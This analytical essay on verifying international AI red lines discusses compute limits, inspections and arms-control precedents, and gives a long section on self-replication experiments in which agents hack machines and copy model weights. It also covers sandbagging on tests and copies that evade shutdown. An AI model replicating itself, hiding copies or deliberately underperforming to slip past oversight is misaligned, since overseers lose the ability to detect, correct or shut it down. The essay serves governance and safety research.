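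Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't reveal who uses it. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that about a fifth of the computing power available to China in November 2026 was in data centres abroad, where Chinese companies rent it. If inspectors found a forbidden run in a rented data centre, they would know the owner at once, but they would need the rental records to learn who was training the model, and the customer could have rented through an intermediary.

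An American rule issued on 16 November addresses part of this. Operators of data centres abroad need a licence before they give Chinese companies access to more than about 760 H100s, and they must ask who their customers are. The rule is meant to limit China's supply of computing power. It would not enforce a strict training limit, because a customer with 760 chips could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 38 days without a licence. As published, the rule also left out data centres inside the United States.

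### Checking declared sites

Inspectors at a declared site already know where the chips are, so they can concentrate on how the chips are being used. Under the draft treaty, each country would have 120 days to declare every group of connected chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents (16 cost about $500,000 in 2025). Inspectors would have continuous access, along with cameras and measurements of power, heat and network traffic.

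A developer planning a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would have to give inspectors its training code, its data and an estimate of the compute. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run before it began.

Inspectors could later check a declared run by repeating parts of it. The developer saves copies of the model at intervals. An inspector resumes training from one copy, using the declared code and data, and checks whether the result matches the next copy. A mismatch means the declaration is wrong. If the copies match, the inspector can compare the compute the declared run needed with the amount the chips could have supplied in that time. A large difference would suggest that the chips were also used for something else.

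The chips could still run existing models, which developers call inference. Scher and colleagues note that training requires chips to exchange far more data than inference does, at least with 2025 methods. Inspectors could therefore require slow connections between chips, which would permit inference but make large training runs impractical. If inspectors could not be sure what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch the chips off.

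AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that with inspectors working alongside staff, running an unapproved training run unnoticed would be like getting a plane off a runway without air-traffic control seeing it. That seems about right for declared sites if the checks are continuous. Monthly visits would be useless, because a site with 100,000 chips could pass 10²⁴ FLOP in seven hours. The comparison doesn't apply to sites that inspectors don't know about, and Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that enforcement would fail first on hidden capacity as limits become stricter.

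The draft treaty relies on satellites, intelligence agencies and whistleblowers to find hidden sites, and would offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. Scher suggests paying them as well. An American programme for reporting financial misconduct gives informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties collected and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Insiders exposed the Soviet Novichok programme, and a defector helped reveal Iraq's work on VX, so human sources have a better record than most methods of detection. They should work best against large projects. The leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers in total, and a government that secretly recruited a few hundred of them would have trouble explaining their absence.

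The draft treaty also allows challenge inspections, but only if its Executive Council agrees unanimously. The council's first members would be the United States and China, so each could veto an inspection of its own territory.

Researchers from both countries have started to work on what their governments might accept. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 24 November 2026) discusses three complementary approaches to verification: oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based. The draft treaty's resident inspectors and whistleblower channels are forms of oversight, since they depend on people seeing what happens and reporting it honestly.

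Dong argues in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* that developers can already use modern cryptography to prove to an outsider that something happened without revealing a model's weights (the values of its parameters) or its data. In principle, a developer could record a training run in a form that it can't alter afterwards, then prove particular facts about the run without handing over the model. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* similarly recommends that governments agree on narrow claims to check and leave everything else private.

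Infrastructure-based methods would presumably use the chips, cables and power supply themselves. For example, a chip could keep a secure record of its own work, or refuse to run without a valid licence. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that chip mechanisms able to resist a capable government would take two to five years to develop. Shih and colleagues describe the available mechanisms as varying in maturity, so an agreement signed soon would depend mostly on inspectors. However good the proofs and chips become, they can only provide evidence about the hardware they cover, so even a perfect record from one data centre can't rule out the existence of another.

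Harack, Trager and colleagues are more optimistic in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025). They made deliberately pessimistic assumptions and still concluded that many AI agreements could be verified without speculative technology, although some would need major investment. They think governments could verify rules on AI development in data centres within a few years with a serious effort. This is compatible with the worry about hidden sites if the limit is high enough that a breach needs a very large data centre.

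### Where compute stops tracking capability

Even if inspectors could perfectly measure the compute used in every training run, they could not infer a model's capability from compute alone, because developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same amount. The compute needed to reach a given level of capability has fallen by about a factor of three each year, according to an estimate that Scher and colleagues use. Some single advances have much larger effects, such as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which reduced the compute needed by an estimated factor of 7.2.

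If the trend continued, a capability that needs 10²⁷ FLOP today would need only 10²⁴ in a little over six years. The limit would have to keep falling to prevent that capability, and it would eventually be too low for satellites to help enforce. A site with 10,000 chips can do about 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a year, and a limit that started at 10²⁷ would drop to that level in just under two years.

This is why the draft treaty would restrict research as well as training. But research is much harder to monitor. Scher cites a study of the algorithmic innovations used in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that developers had produced around half of these innovations with less than 8 H100-equivalents. He calls a cluster that small "effectively undetectable". It would also be too small to require declaration under the treaty.

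Many ideas that succeed in small experiments fail in large ones, and some of the most important innovations help far more at large scale. To confirm that an idea improves frontier models, researchers would therefore need more chips, which would make them easier to find. So enforcers of a ban might detect the later stages of research but miss most of the early ones.

Scher lists 28 ways to check compliance with restrictions on research, including interviews, search warrants, sting operations, software that reviews a company's code and auditors based in its offices. Most work best on known organisations that broadly obey the law. He guesses that criminal penalties would cut work on frontier AI to between 1 and 10 percent of its previous level, but calls the figure speculative. Even that much work could allow steady progress if AI systems did most of the research, because they are easy to copy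 and much harder to find than human researchers. But people would object less to intrusive monitoring of AI systems than of scientists.

Developers can also improve a model after its main training, called pre-training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the parameters to make successful behaviour more likely. Much of the work is generating attempts, which looks a lot like ordinary inference. Slow connections between chips would probably hinder reinforcement learning less than pre-training, so the method inspectors would use to tell permitted inference from forbidden training may not detect it.

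The draft treaty counts reinforcement learning towards its limits, but its limit on further training of existing models is very hard to enforce. Scher and colleagues chose the 16-chip threshold because a cluster that size would need two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, assuming it ran fast, low-precision arithmetic efficiently. On the same assumptions, it would reach the 10²³ FLOP limit for existing models in 73 days. Someone could download a powerful model and train it past the legal limit within three months, using chips that nobody had to declare.

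In distillation, a developer uses the outputs of a more capable model to train another one. The second model benefits from the compute that went into the first, but only its own training counts towards its total. Lin reports in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* that Anthropic accused several Chinese companies, including Zhipu and Moonshot, of distilling its models without permission. Moonshot says its Kimi K3 model improved because of design changes, not distillation. A compute limit could miss either kind of improvement.

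New flagship models still depend heavily on compute. Lin reports that American restrictions on rented chips could push Zhipu's next model, originally expected in November, into 2027. A person familiar with Moonshot's operations said that losing all its overseas computing could stretch the time between major releases from about six months to more than a year. Such delays indicate that compute is still a useful proxy for capability.

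### What a failed test leaves open

Governments could use capability tests to make up for some of these weaknesses. Under the draft treaty, inspectors could request copies of models during monitored runs and pause training if a model showed worrying abilities. Scher also proposes testing models for capability gains that their declared training can't explain, which would be evidence that someone had used a forbidden method or more compute than they admitted.

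A low score is much weaker evidence, because a test shows only what a model did under particular conditions. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (2022), Kojima and colleagues raised the share of a set of arithmetic problems that a version of GPT-3 solved from about 18 percent to about 79 percent by adding the instruction "Let's think step by step." The model had not changed, and a tester who had not thought of the instruction would have badly underestimated it. Better tools, more time or cheap extra training can reveal further abilities after the official test.

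Running the same test many times only partly solves this. Suppose a model fails a task 100 times out of 100. If its true success rate were 3 percent, that would happen about one time in twenty (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), so testers could be fairly confident that the rate is no higher. But at a 3 percent success rate, someone who makes 100 attempts has about a 95 percent chance of succeeding at least once. The calculation also applies only to the instructions and tools that the testers used, and it assumes the model performed as well as it could. A model that recognised the test could deliberately do badly, which is the danger that IDAIS's red line on deception is meant to address.

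Tests can show that a model has crossed a capability threshold, but not that it hasn't. IDAIS wants developers to bear the burden of proof, which no developer could meet by testing alone. But a developer could show inspectors how many chips it used and for how long. This is the best argument for limiting compute, even though compute is an imperfect measure of the danger.

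## Building self-replicating systems

A limit on training compute would do little to stop AI systems from copying themselves, because a model small enough to run on a single processor has already copied itself in tests. A red line on self-replication therefore has to cover the ability itself or its use by people and AI systems.

### What counts as self-replication

An AI agent replicates itself if it obtains computing resources, copies its model's weights onto them, starts the copy and keeps it running, all without human help. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, define the ability as being able to "independently create and maintain copies of itself". Maintaining the copy matters as much as making it, because weights stored on a disk do nothing until they are run, and a copy that disappears when somebody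 restarts the machine poses little threat.

A rule against an AI system copying itself would permit it to install a different model, even though this also leaves an AI agent running on somebody else's computer. When researchers tested Claude and GPT models in 2026, they had the models install Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen, because the weights of Claude and GPT are not public.

Authorisation is even harder to establish. Starting another copy of a model can be routine maintenance or a breach, depending on whether someone entitled to approve it did so. Companies start extra copies whenever demand rises, and an agent can do this for them. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes a test in which agents have to balance the load on a service, and researchers observe whether they replicate themselves to do it.

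### Four things a ban could forbid

A treaty could ban building a system that can replicate itself, testing whether a system can do so, releasing such a system, or replication without authorisation. The choice affects who is in breach. In an experiment that the American group Palisade Research published in May 2026, a small version of Alibaba's Qwen model spread across four computers. A ban on building such a system would put Alibaba in breach, perhaps without its knowledge, and so would a ban on releasing one. A ban on testing would put Palisade in breach. Nobody would have breached a ban on unauthorised replication, because the researchers had asked for the copies.

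The published proposals would mostly ban building self-replicating systems. IDAIS's red line covers the ability to self-replicate, and the Global Call's covers development as well as deployment. Both texts mention permission only to describe the ability they would ban, so an unauthorised copy would be evidence of an earlier breach.

Neither proposal would forbid testing, and a ban on the ability could hardly work without testing. But a realistic test is dangerous, since the surest way to learn whether a model could survive on the open internet is to run it there. Uuk and colleagues suspect that responsible researchers may never obtain strong real-world evidence about the most dangerous abilities. A treaty could sensibly regulate how researchers isolate these tests, especially since agents escaped from capability tests in 2026.

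### The Fudan study and RepliBench

In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that AI systems could already replicate themselves (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2024, *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*). They tested agents running on Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, two freely available models with about 70 billion parameters each. The Llama agent replicated itself in 50 percent of trials and the Qwen agent in 90 percent. The researchers also reported that the agents could use this ability to avoid being shut down or to create a chain of copies.

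This was surprising because earlier evaluators had found that stronger models couldn't do it. *Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line?*, a forum post written a few weeks later, found statistical gaps in the study and noted that the agents had made their copies on a separate filesystem. A filesystem is a way of organising stored files, so putting a copy on a new one is much easier than renting a machine under a false name or staying hidden on a stranger's server.

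A follow-up paper, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), replied that earlier evaluators had tested only separate subtasks, while the Fudan team tested the task from end to end. Much of the disagreement is about where the task ends. IDAIS's wording mentions only copying, so the Fudan team could fairly say that its agents had the forbidden ability. However, the team had not shown that a copy could earn enough to cover its costs or stay undetected.

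In April 2025, the UK AI Security Institute published RepliBench, a set of 20 evaluations that separately test the skills an AI system needs to replicate itself. The system must be able to obtain its weights, obtain computing power, copy itself onto it and stay there. One task is to buy computing power from a cloud provider, and another is to pass financial companies' identity checks.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published that December, gives results for 11 of the 20 evaluations. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5 percent of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60 percent of the time. The institute still considered models unlikely to succeed in real conditions, because the tasks are simplified and a real attempt would need several actions in sequence, undetected. Models did best at obtaining money and computing power,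 and struggled to copy themselves onto a machine and keep their access to it.

If replication had four stages and an agent passed each one 60 percent of the time, independently, it would complete all four about 13 percent of the time (0.6⁴ ≈ 0.13). Over ten attempts, it would have about a 75 percent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.87¹⁰ ≈ 0.75). How many attempts it gets depends on whether anyone notices the failures.

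Uuk and colleagues reviewed the Fudan team's work and RepliBench, and rated the evidence for autonomous replication "speculative". They chose that label because the two sets of findings conflicted, not because they thought replication unlikely. Their review covers only models available by mid-2025.

### Results from 2026

In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged that current systems could not yet combine the abilities needed to escape human control over long periods in real environments. Three months later, Palisade's *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) reported agents that broke into other computers and started working copies of themselves there. Palisade had planted security flaws in the target machines and told the agents to find and use them.

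Success rates varied widely, according to Antena 3's *Autoreplicarea inteligenței artificiale nu mai e SF*. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81 percent of tests and GPT-5.4 in 33 percent, in both cases by installing Qwen. A Qwen model with 122 billion parameters copied itself in 19 percent of attempts, and one with 27 billion in 33 percent. Bigger models are not necessarily better at this, perhaps partly because they have more data to move and need a more powerful destination machine. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* quotes an expert who found the trend more striking than the rates, since the best result for Anthropic's models had been 6 percent a year earlier.

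In Palisade's longest demonstration, the 27-billion-parameter Qwen model spread across computers in Canada, the United States, Finland and India after a single instruction. It made three copies in succession in 2 hours and 41 minutes, or about 54 minutes each. The last copy was still working when the researchers stopped the demonstration.

Jamieson O'Reilly, a security expert who was not involved in the research, compared the test environments to "soft jelly" and expected much less alarming results on a company network with even moderate monitoring (Futurism, *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*). He also pointed out that ordinary malware has copied itself between computers for decades.

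Anthropic then looked at much cheaper hardware. Zhou and Freeman (2026) report two main experiments in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*. They split a Google model with 26 billion parameters across 15 Android TV boxes, which cost about $55 each, to see whether it would run at all. It ran at 0.39 tokens a second, according to Saxton (2026) in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*. At that speed, an agent would need about three days to complete a task that required writing 100,000 tokens.

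In the other experiment, Zhou and Freeman simulated a network of eight such devices and placed an agent on one of them with instructions to spread. GLM-5.2, a much larger open-weight model, reached all eight in four of five trials. Models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could do many of the steps but made mistakes when they had to combine them. Zhou and Freeman estimate that small models will match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate.

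Gregory Kurtzer, a software executive, dismissed the study as "engineered to succeed". Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, reports his objections that Anthropic's own software launched the agents, the agents had instructions to spread, and the target devices required no login. Zhou and Freeman largely concede this, describing the results as an upper bound and writing that "we don't yet have a full rogue replicator".

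Kurtzer makes a good point about the missing login, but it matters less for TV boxes than for company servers, because many cheap devices are badly protected. His point about instructions matters less for this red line than he suggests, because a ban on an ability covers what a system can do when told to, and somebody might tell it to. Instructions matter a great deal for a different worry, that a system might replicate on its own initiative. Models have tried to copy themselves in some controlled tests, but Palisade notes that particular features of the situation typically prompted them to. The UK AI Security Institute had seen no spontaneous attempts by the end of 2025.

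By October 2026, agents could complete the whole replication process on machines that researchers had made easy to break into. Gulf News' *AI could soon copy itself across smart TVs, home devices, Anthropic warns* pointed out that nobody had publicly shown an agent spreading unaided across real household devices.

### An ability outsiders cannot see

The ability to replicate looks the same from the outside as the ability to manage servers well, and it can emerge without any developer aiming for it. An agent that can set up software on an unfamiliar machine, recover from errors and keep a service running has most of what it needs to keep a copy of itself running. The UK AI Security Institute found that between late 2023 and mid-2025, as scores rose on RepliBench, a test of replication skills, models also went from almost never completing software tasks that take a person an hour to completing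 them more than 40 percent of the time.

A developer might not know that its model breaches the ban. In Anthropic's experiments, letting small models leave notes for later copies raised their success at one setup task from 45 percent to as much as 84 percent. A developer that had tested the model without notes could have honestly reported a much lower score. A rival government would know even less, because it sees neither the model nor the tests.

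If a developer publishes a model's weights, outsiders can, without the developer's cooperation, download the model and establish whether it has the forbidden ability. This is why Palisade could test Qwen and Anthropic could test GLM-5.2. But outsiders can do this only after release, when the developer can no longer take the model back.

Release is by far the easiest of the four acts to observe, because a developer that wants users has to announce what it is offering. Outsiders learn at once who released the model and when. They might still disagree about whether it can replicate, but they can examine it. Tests are visible only if the researchers publish them or something goes wrong. A ban on testing would mainly silence researchers who publish, like Palisade's, and would be hard to enforce against a company that tests in private.

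### Would anyone notice a copy?

A running copy of a model has to use someone's machine and electricity, and often an account and money as well. These leave records, but how useful the records are depends on where the copy runs. Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns* quotes Anthropic's researchers, who suggest that a model might, for example, run slowly on insecure devices, break into data centres, or cheat people out of computing credits.

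| Where the copy runs | Who holds the records | What might reveal it | Who could stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rented cloud servers | The cloud company and the payment company | A false identity or a disputed payment | The cloud company |
| A company's servers | The company | Large transfers and unusually busy processors | The company |
| Household devices | Mostly nobody | Slow devices or odd traffic | Each owner, or the manufacturer |

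A cloud company has the best records and can close an account in seconds. But a customer running Qwen on a rented server looks normal, because many people do this lawfully. To spot a self-replicating system, the company would have to find out that no person was behind the account. Its identity checks are meant to do this, but the best models tested by the UK AI Security Institute already did well at obtaining computing power, one of the stages of self-replication.

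On a company's own network, a large model should be easier to catch when it copies itself. O'Reilly thinks that sending 100 gigabytes to each newly hacked machine would be so conspicuous that defenders would almost certainly catch the agent. This is convincing for large models. Nolan reports that some frontier models may have more than 5 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, a copy of a 5-trillion-parameter model would take up 5 terabytes and need at least 63 H100s just to hold it in memory, so it could run only in places with professional staff. The argument is weaker for a model with 9 billion parameters, which takes up only 4.5 gigabytes when compressed to half a byte per parameter, about as much as a film.

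Someone also has to notice the copy quickly. Hugging Face took between two and five days to detect the agents that attacked it in July 2026. A chain that gained a machine every 54 minutes, as Palisade's did, would add more than 50 machines in two days. Most real machines would be harder to break into than Palisade's, so this is close to a worst case.

Household devices present the opposite problem, because growth there is slow but hardly anyone is watching. Zhou and Freeman expect the number of copies to double in a matter of days. If it doubled every three days, one copy would become about 1,000 in a month and about a million in two months. Kimwolf, a network of hijacked Android devices that Cybernews described in 2025, had more than 1.8 million devices. It attracted worldwide attention when it briefly overtook Google in a ranking of top websites, but an investigator would much prefer to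 find the copies while there are only about 1,000.

By then, stopping them would take a large effort. With a doubling time of three days, defenders would have to remove about 21 percent of all copies every day to keep the number steady (1 − 2^(−1/3) ≈ 0.21). If they missed a few, the growth could start again. A manufacturer could close the security flaw on every device at once with an update, but makers of $55 TV boxes do not always provide updates. Zhou and Freeman also warn that an AI agent, unlike ordinary malware, could work out how to use unfamiliar devices. In their tests, a 9-billion-parameter model ran on eight of nine types of hardware.

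Jeffrey Ladish, Palisade's director, fears that the world is approaching a point where no one could shut down a rogue AI that had copied itself to thousands of computers. This seems too pessimistic for the largest models, because relatively few sites can run them and each site's owner can cut the power. He may be right about small models. Uuk and colleagues say that nobody may be able to detect, attribute or recover from the most severe cases, which makes monitoring after release necessary but not sufficient.

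Even if investigators discovered the replication early, they might not be able to tell who was to blame. Suppose they found copies of Qwen that an agent running on Claude had installed. Alibaba made the model that was spreading, Anthropic made the model that installed it, and an unknown customer may or may not have asked for the copying. Palisade distinguishes replication that people start deliberately from replication that an agent starts by itself, but the copies could look identical in both cases. As with cyberattacks, the original agent's instructions would show which had happened, but investigators might not have access to them.

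### Would the ban catch ordinary agents?

Critics can object that banning the ability to self-replicate would outlaw much of what people now use AI agents for, such as installing software, renting servers and fixing problems without help. If the Fudan team was right, freely available models had this ability by 2024, and Palisade's results suggest that several commercial models had it by 2026. Read literally, IDAIS's wording might require developers to withdraw all of these models. Governments would almost certainly refuse, or would define the ability so narrowly that no current model had it.

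The best reply is to leave the ability legal but require safeguards for models that have it. Past versions of OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety policies did this for autonomous replication, according to Palisade. A treaty could forbid developers from running or releasing such a model unless they had secured its weights, limited what its agents may do without approval and kept records of what they did. An inspector can check whether these precautions exist without proving what the model might do outside a test.

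This works for a model that stays on its developer's servers but not for one that anyone can download. The UK AI Security Institute notes that users of open-weight models can cheaply remove a model's trained refusals and switch off any monitoring, and that the developer can't fix weaknesses after release. So requiring lasting safeguards on a model that can replicate would amount to banning the publication of its weights. The ban would seriously hurt the researchers and small companies that rely on open models, and the developers, many of them Chinese, that publish them. Anthropic would lose less than most because it sells access to closed models, which is a reason to want independent tests of its warning.

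Without a limit on open weights, though, the safeguards would provide only a short delay. The UK AI Security Institute's report put the gap between closed and open models at four to eight months. No rule can recall the copies of GLM-5.2 and the Qwen models already on people's computers.

For those models, governments would have to make replication harder by securing the machines that copies could run on, as Anthropic's researchers also recommend. Since April 2024 Britain has banned the sale of internet-connected consumer devices with universal default passwords, and an inspector can check compliance by buying a device such as a TV box.

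## Should red lines be drawn where breaches leave traces?

Drafters of international red lines could follow the example of Britain's ban on default passwords and start with lines whose breaches leave evidence outsiders can find. Governments would probably agree on such lines sooner, but the lines might leave out some of the worst dangers.

### The argument for visible breaches

When anyone can see a breach, governments can act on a shared fact without having to trust one country's intelligence agency. They also need fewer inspectors, because satellites or victims supply much of the evidence. States banned the use of gas in 1925, 68 years before they banned its production. In *Dual Use Deception*, a 2023 study of why some weapons are easier to control than others, Vaynman and Volpe point out that the 1925 ban covered only the "most observable" use on the battlefield.

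Something similar happened with nuclear testing. In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all tests. Seismologists could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so the United States wanted to inspect suspicious sites on Soviet territory. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, recounts that the United States asked for seven inspections a year and Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, offered three. The two sides also disagreed on other points, including how the inspections would work. The treaty they signed that August banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground tests, the only kind that needed inspectors on the ground.

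Daley describes both numbers as political judgements about how much doubt a government should accept, and neither came from seismology. As an invented example, suppose the Soviet Union had 50 unexplained tremors a year and one was a secret test. Inspectors who picked tremors at random would find the test 6 percent of the time with three visits and 14 percent with seven. They would do better by choosing the most suspicious tremors, but neither three visits nor seven would have brought them close to certainty.

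The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout, but the United States and the Soviet Union carried out more nuclear tests after it than before, with all the later ones underground. Governments did not finish a treaty against all tests until 1996, and it has still not taken effect. An international network of about 300 sensor stations now looks for signs of nuclear explosions, according to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023), so underground tests are much easier to detect than they were in 1963.

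The history of chemical and nuclear weapons shows that a ban on visible acts can come first, but it doesn't show that such a ban brings a wider one closer. The 1963 test ban treaty may have delayed a full ban, because governments faced less pressure to end testing once fallout stopped alarming the public. Governments also may not act on a breach they all know about. They knew about many gas attacks and did little. The strongest argument for banning visible acts first is that breaches take less inspection to detect.

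Visibility does not guarantee restraint either. CNAS (2022), an American defence think tank, contrasts the successful ban on blinding lasers with failed attempts to limit submarine warfare and the bombing of cities. The limits on bombing failed even though the bombing of a city is easy to see. CNAS thinks a ban on all military AI is probably infeasible but sees some potential for banning particular uses.

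### What a visible line can miss

For some dangers, the first sign of a breach may be the catastrophe itself. If an AI system orders a nuclear launch, outsiders will first learn of the breach when the missiles are launched. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that governments manage how states use AI instead of limiting what they possess, but acknowledge that states could then respond only after the damage is done.

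Drafters can partly solve the problem of detecting breaches by banning activities that leave traces during preparation. In the 1920s, the naval powers limited battleships without inspectors because a battleship took years to build in an open shipyard, and spies would notice it long before it could fight. A very large training run also needs a conspicuous site and months of work. This approach doesn't help with a ban on delegating nuclear launch decisions to software, which requires neither.

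A ban on use also leaves the forbidden ability in place, so a government could break the ban suddenly. R Street's *AI Dialogue with China* cites the naval treaties as a warning. When Japan withdrew in 1934, the other powers had spent years planning their fleets around limits that Japan no longer accepted. But Japan had to give two years' notice and then build the ships, so its rivals had time to respond. A government with a trained model could start using it for a forbidden purpose within minutes.

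Banning development would not remove this problem for models that developers have already released. Leaving the ability in place can even help deter its use, as armies' gas stockpiles helped deter gas attacks. An ability to hack back might also deter a cyberattack. But it is hard to see how threatening to delegate one's own nuclear launches to AI would be a sensible deterrent.

Drafters who choose red lines because breaches would be visible may also neglect the gravest dangers. They could write an enforceable ban on impersonating foreign ministries and do nothing about systems that nobody can shut down. The impersonation ban might still prevent more harm. Suppose that a disaster would do 1,000 units of harm and an uncheckable ban lowers its chance by 0.1 percentage points, preventing one unit on average. A checkable ban that lowers the chance of a 20-unit harm by ten percentage points prevents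 two. But if the uncheckable ban lowered the chance of disaster by 0.3 points, it would prevent three units, and nobody can estimate such small effects accurately.

Governments can agree to both bans. A more serious problem is that a ban on visible acts may push people towards hidden ones, as the 1963 test ban treaty moved nuclear tests underground. A limit on large training runs would encourage developers to improve algorithms and further train existing models, which outsiders would find much harder to monitor.

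Outsiders can sometimes see an act, such as a drone strike or a flood of posts, but not what part AI played in it. Knowing what a state owns doesn't settle the question because, as the national security site Lawfare notes, you can't predict from a state's possession of AI how it intends to use it. The usual remedy, as with cyberattacks, is to ban the effect, whatever caused it.

The ban on blinding lasers suggests that red lines need not always be drawn where breaches leave traces. The 1995 protocol forbids lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently, but it does not cover accidental blinding by other, lawful lasers. An eye injury therefore does not prove a breach, yet the ban has held. The most likely reason is that armies never wanted these weapons very much. Governments may keep a red line on using AI in nuclear launch for a similar reason, even though nobody else can check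 whether they do.

### Why governments refuse inspectors

Inspections could help detect breaches that leave no visible trace. But governments often refuse them even when they are complying, because access that proves compliance also reveals weaknesses that a rival could exploit (Coe and Vaynman, 2019, *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*).

This helps explain why Iraq obstructed inspectors after it had given up its weapons programmes. The office that had hidden those programmes also protected Saddam Hussein, and the United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. Saddam seems to have worried mainly about his own survival, but American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons.

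Britain opposed inspections in the early 1930s partly because they would have shown how few military supplies it had. The minister in charge of the navy called this the "bareness of the cupboard". France relied on a British promise of protection against Germany, and might have stopped believing in it if inspections had revealed the shortage.

Coe and Vaynman express the problem as a bargain between a state that might arm secretly and a rival that monitors it. Let *p* be the chance that secret arming succeeds in a given period, *k* its cost, and *G* the value of success compared with being punished. Let *S* be the most that the rival can offer for compliance, and *d* the chance of detecting an attempt before it succeeds. Leaving out the model's discount for future gains, the state complies if

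(*p* + *d* × (1 − *p*)) × *S* ≥ *p* × *G* − *k*

The left side is the reward that the state expects to lose by cheating, and the right side is its expected gain. With invented values of *p* = 0.1, *k* = 1, *S* = 10 and *G* = 60, the rival must detect at least 44 percent of attempts. If *G* rises to 100, the rival must detect at least 89 percent. Suppose any monitoring able to detect more than 60 percent would reveal so much that the rival would rather attack than keep the agreement. A deal is then possible when *G* is 60 but not when it is 100.

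Applied to AI, the model implies that agreement becomes harder as the expected military advantage grows. It also gives a reason to begin with large training sites, which satellites can find without anyone's permission. Coe and Vaynman write that inspectors can check the production of nuclear bomb material at a few large plants, but a state could turn the material into bombs at any of its military bases. Training a frontier model resembles producing the material, and giving the model a military role resembles assembling the bomb. If the analogy holds, AI development may be easier to check than some uses, the reverse of the pattern for chemical weapons.

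Vaynman and Volpe assess a technology by how easily outsiders can distinguish its military form from its civilian one, and by how widely armies and industries use it. If the two forms look alike, inspectors must look more closely. If the technology is widely used, closer inspection exposes more unrelated secrets. Technologies with both problems fall into what they call a "dead zone" for arms control.

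They examined 24 technologies over 29 periods and judged that 23 of these strongly supported their theory. They devised the theory and graded the cases themselves, so the result should be treated with some caution. But their example of anti-satellite weapons is persuasive. American and Soviet negotiators tried to ban these weapons in the late 1970s and again in the 1980s. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it, so the Soviet Union wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle. The United States refused, and neither country would accept inspections close enough to settle such questions.

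Vaynman and Volpe expect military AI to fall into the dead zone because it will look like civilian AI and have uses almost everywhere. They conclude that efforts to control it will face insurmountable challenges. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, are more hopeful and argue that governments can constrain frontier AI development in ways that outsiders can verify and audit.

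The pessimistic conclusion seems right for software in weapons and command systems, but not for every AI red line. Outsiders can't see whether a large data centre is training a forbidden model, but they may not need to if the rule limits the size of the site.

The history of missile limits suggests that governments can also make military uses of a technology easier to distinguish from civilian ones. Superpower talks on freezing missile numbers failed in the 1960s, but talks on limiting them succeeded in the 1970s. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites. Vaynman and Volpe give more weight to the Soviet Union's move of its missiles into underground silos, which made them easier to tell apart from spacecraft, still launched from large surface pads. Both changes probably helped. For AI, states could keep military computing and commercial training in separate buildings, so that inspectors could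 enter the commercial sites without seeing defence work.

Daley applies this research to an imagined agreement that would require the United States and China to declare any training run above a set size before it starts. Neither would have to stop training, but each would get some warning of what the other was doing. He considers this a weaker but more plausible bargain than a cap. It works only if neither country expects a small lead to turn into lasting dominance, because a country that did would not want to warn its rival.

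Daley mainly predicts that better monitoring could make agreement harder. Records of chip use might show how often a laboratory runs experiments or how quickly a country could mobilise its computers, and future AI systems might extract more from stored data. A government that fears revealing this will share less, so its rival becomes less certain and asks for more access. Opponents of the agreement in both countries can then use the uncertainty to demand a standard that no inspection could meet.

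He proposes monitoring that separates proof of compliance from all other information and lets the inspected country verify what inspectors collected and kept. Researchers have tested methods for limiting disclosure, but only on six narrow tasks and not against a hostile government.

The 1987 treaty that eliminated American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles is an encouraging precedent. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised it could not accept them on its own territory. The negotiators settled for more limited access, including a sensor at one factory that could detect whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. A chip that reported only whether a training run had passed a limit would do something similar, if both countries trusted it.

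### Making a breach easier to see

Drafters can choose a red line that is already visible, or add duties that make a hidden breach easier to find.

| Measure | What it reveals | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict a proxy | A large site or training run | Developers can reach the same capability with less |
| Require declarations and records | A missing or false declaration | Records expose other secrets |
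| Make developers report incidents | Accidents that victims have missed | It depends on the developer noticing and being honest |
| Use the US–China incident channel | Each government's account of an event | Neither has to prove its account |

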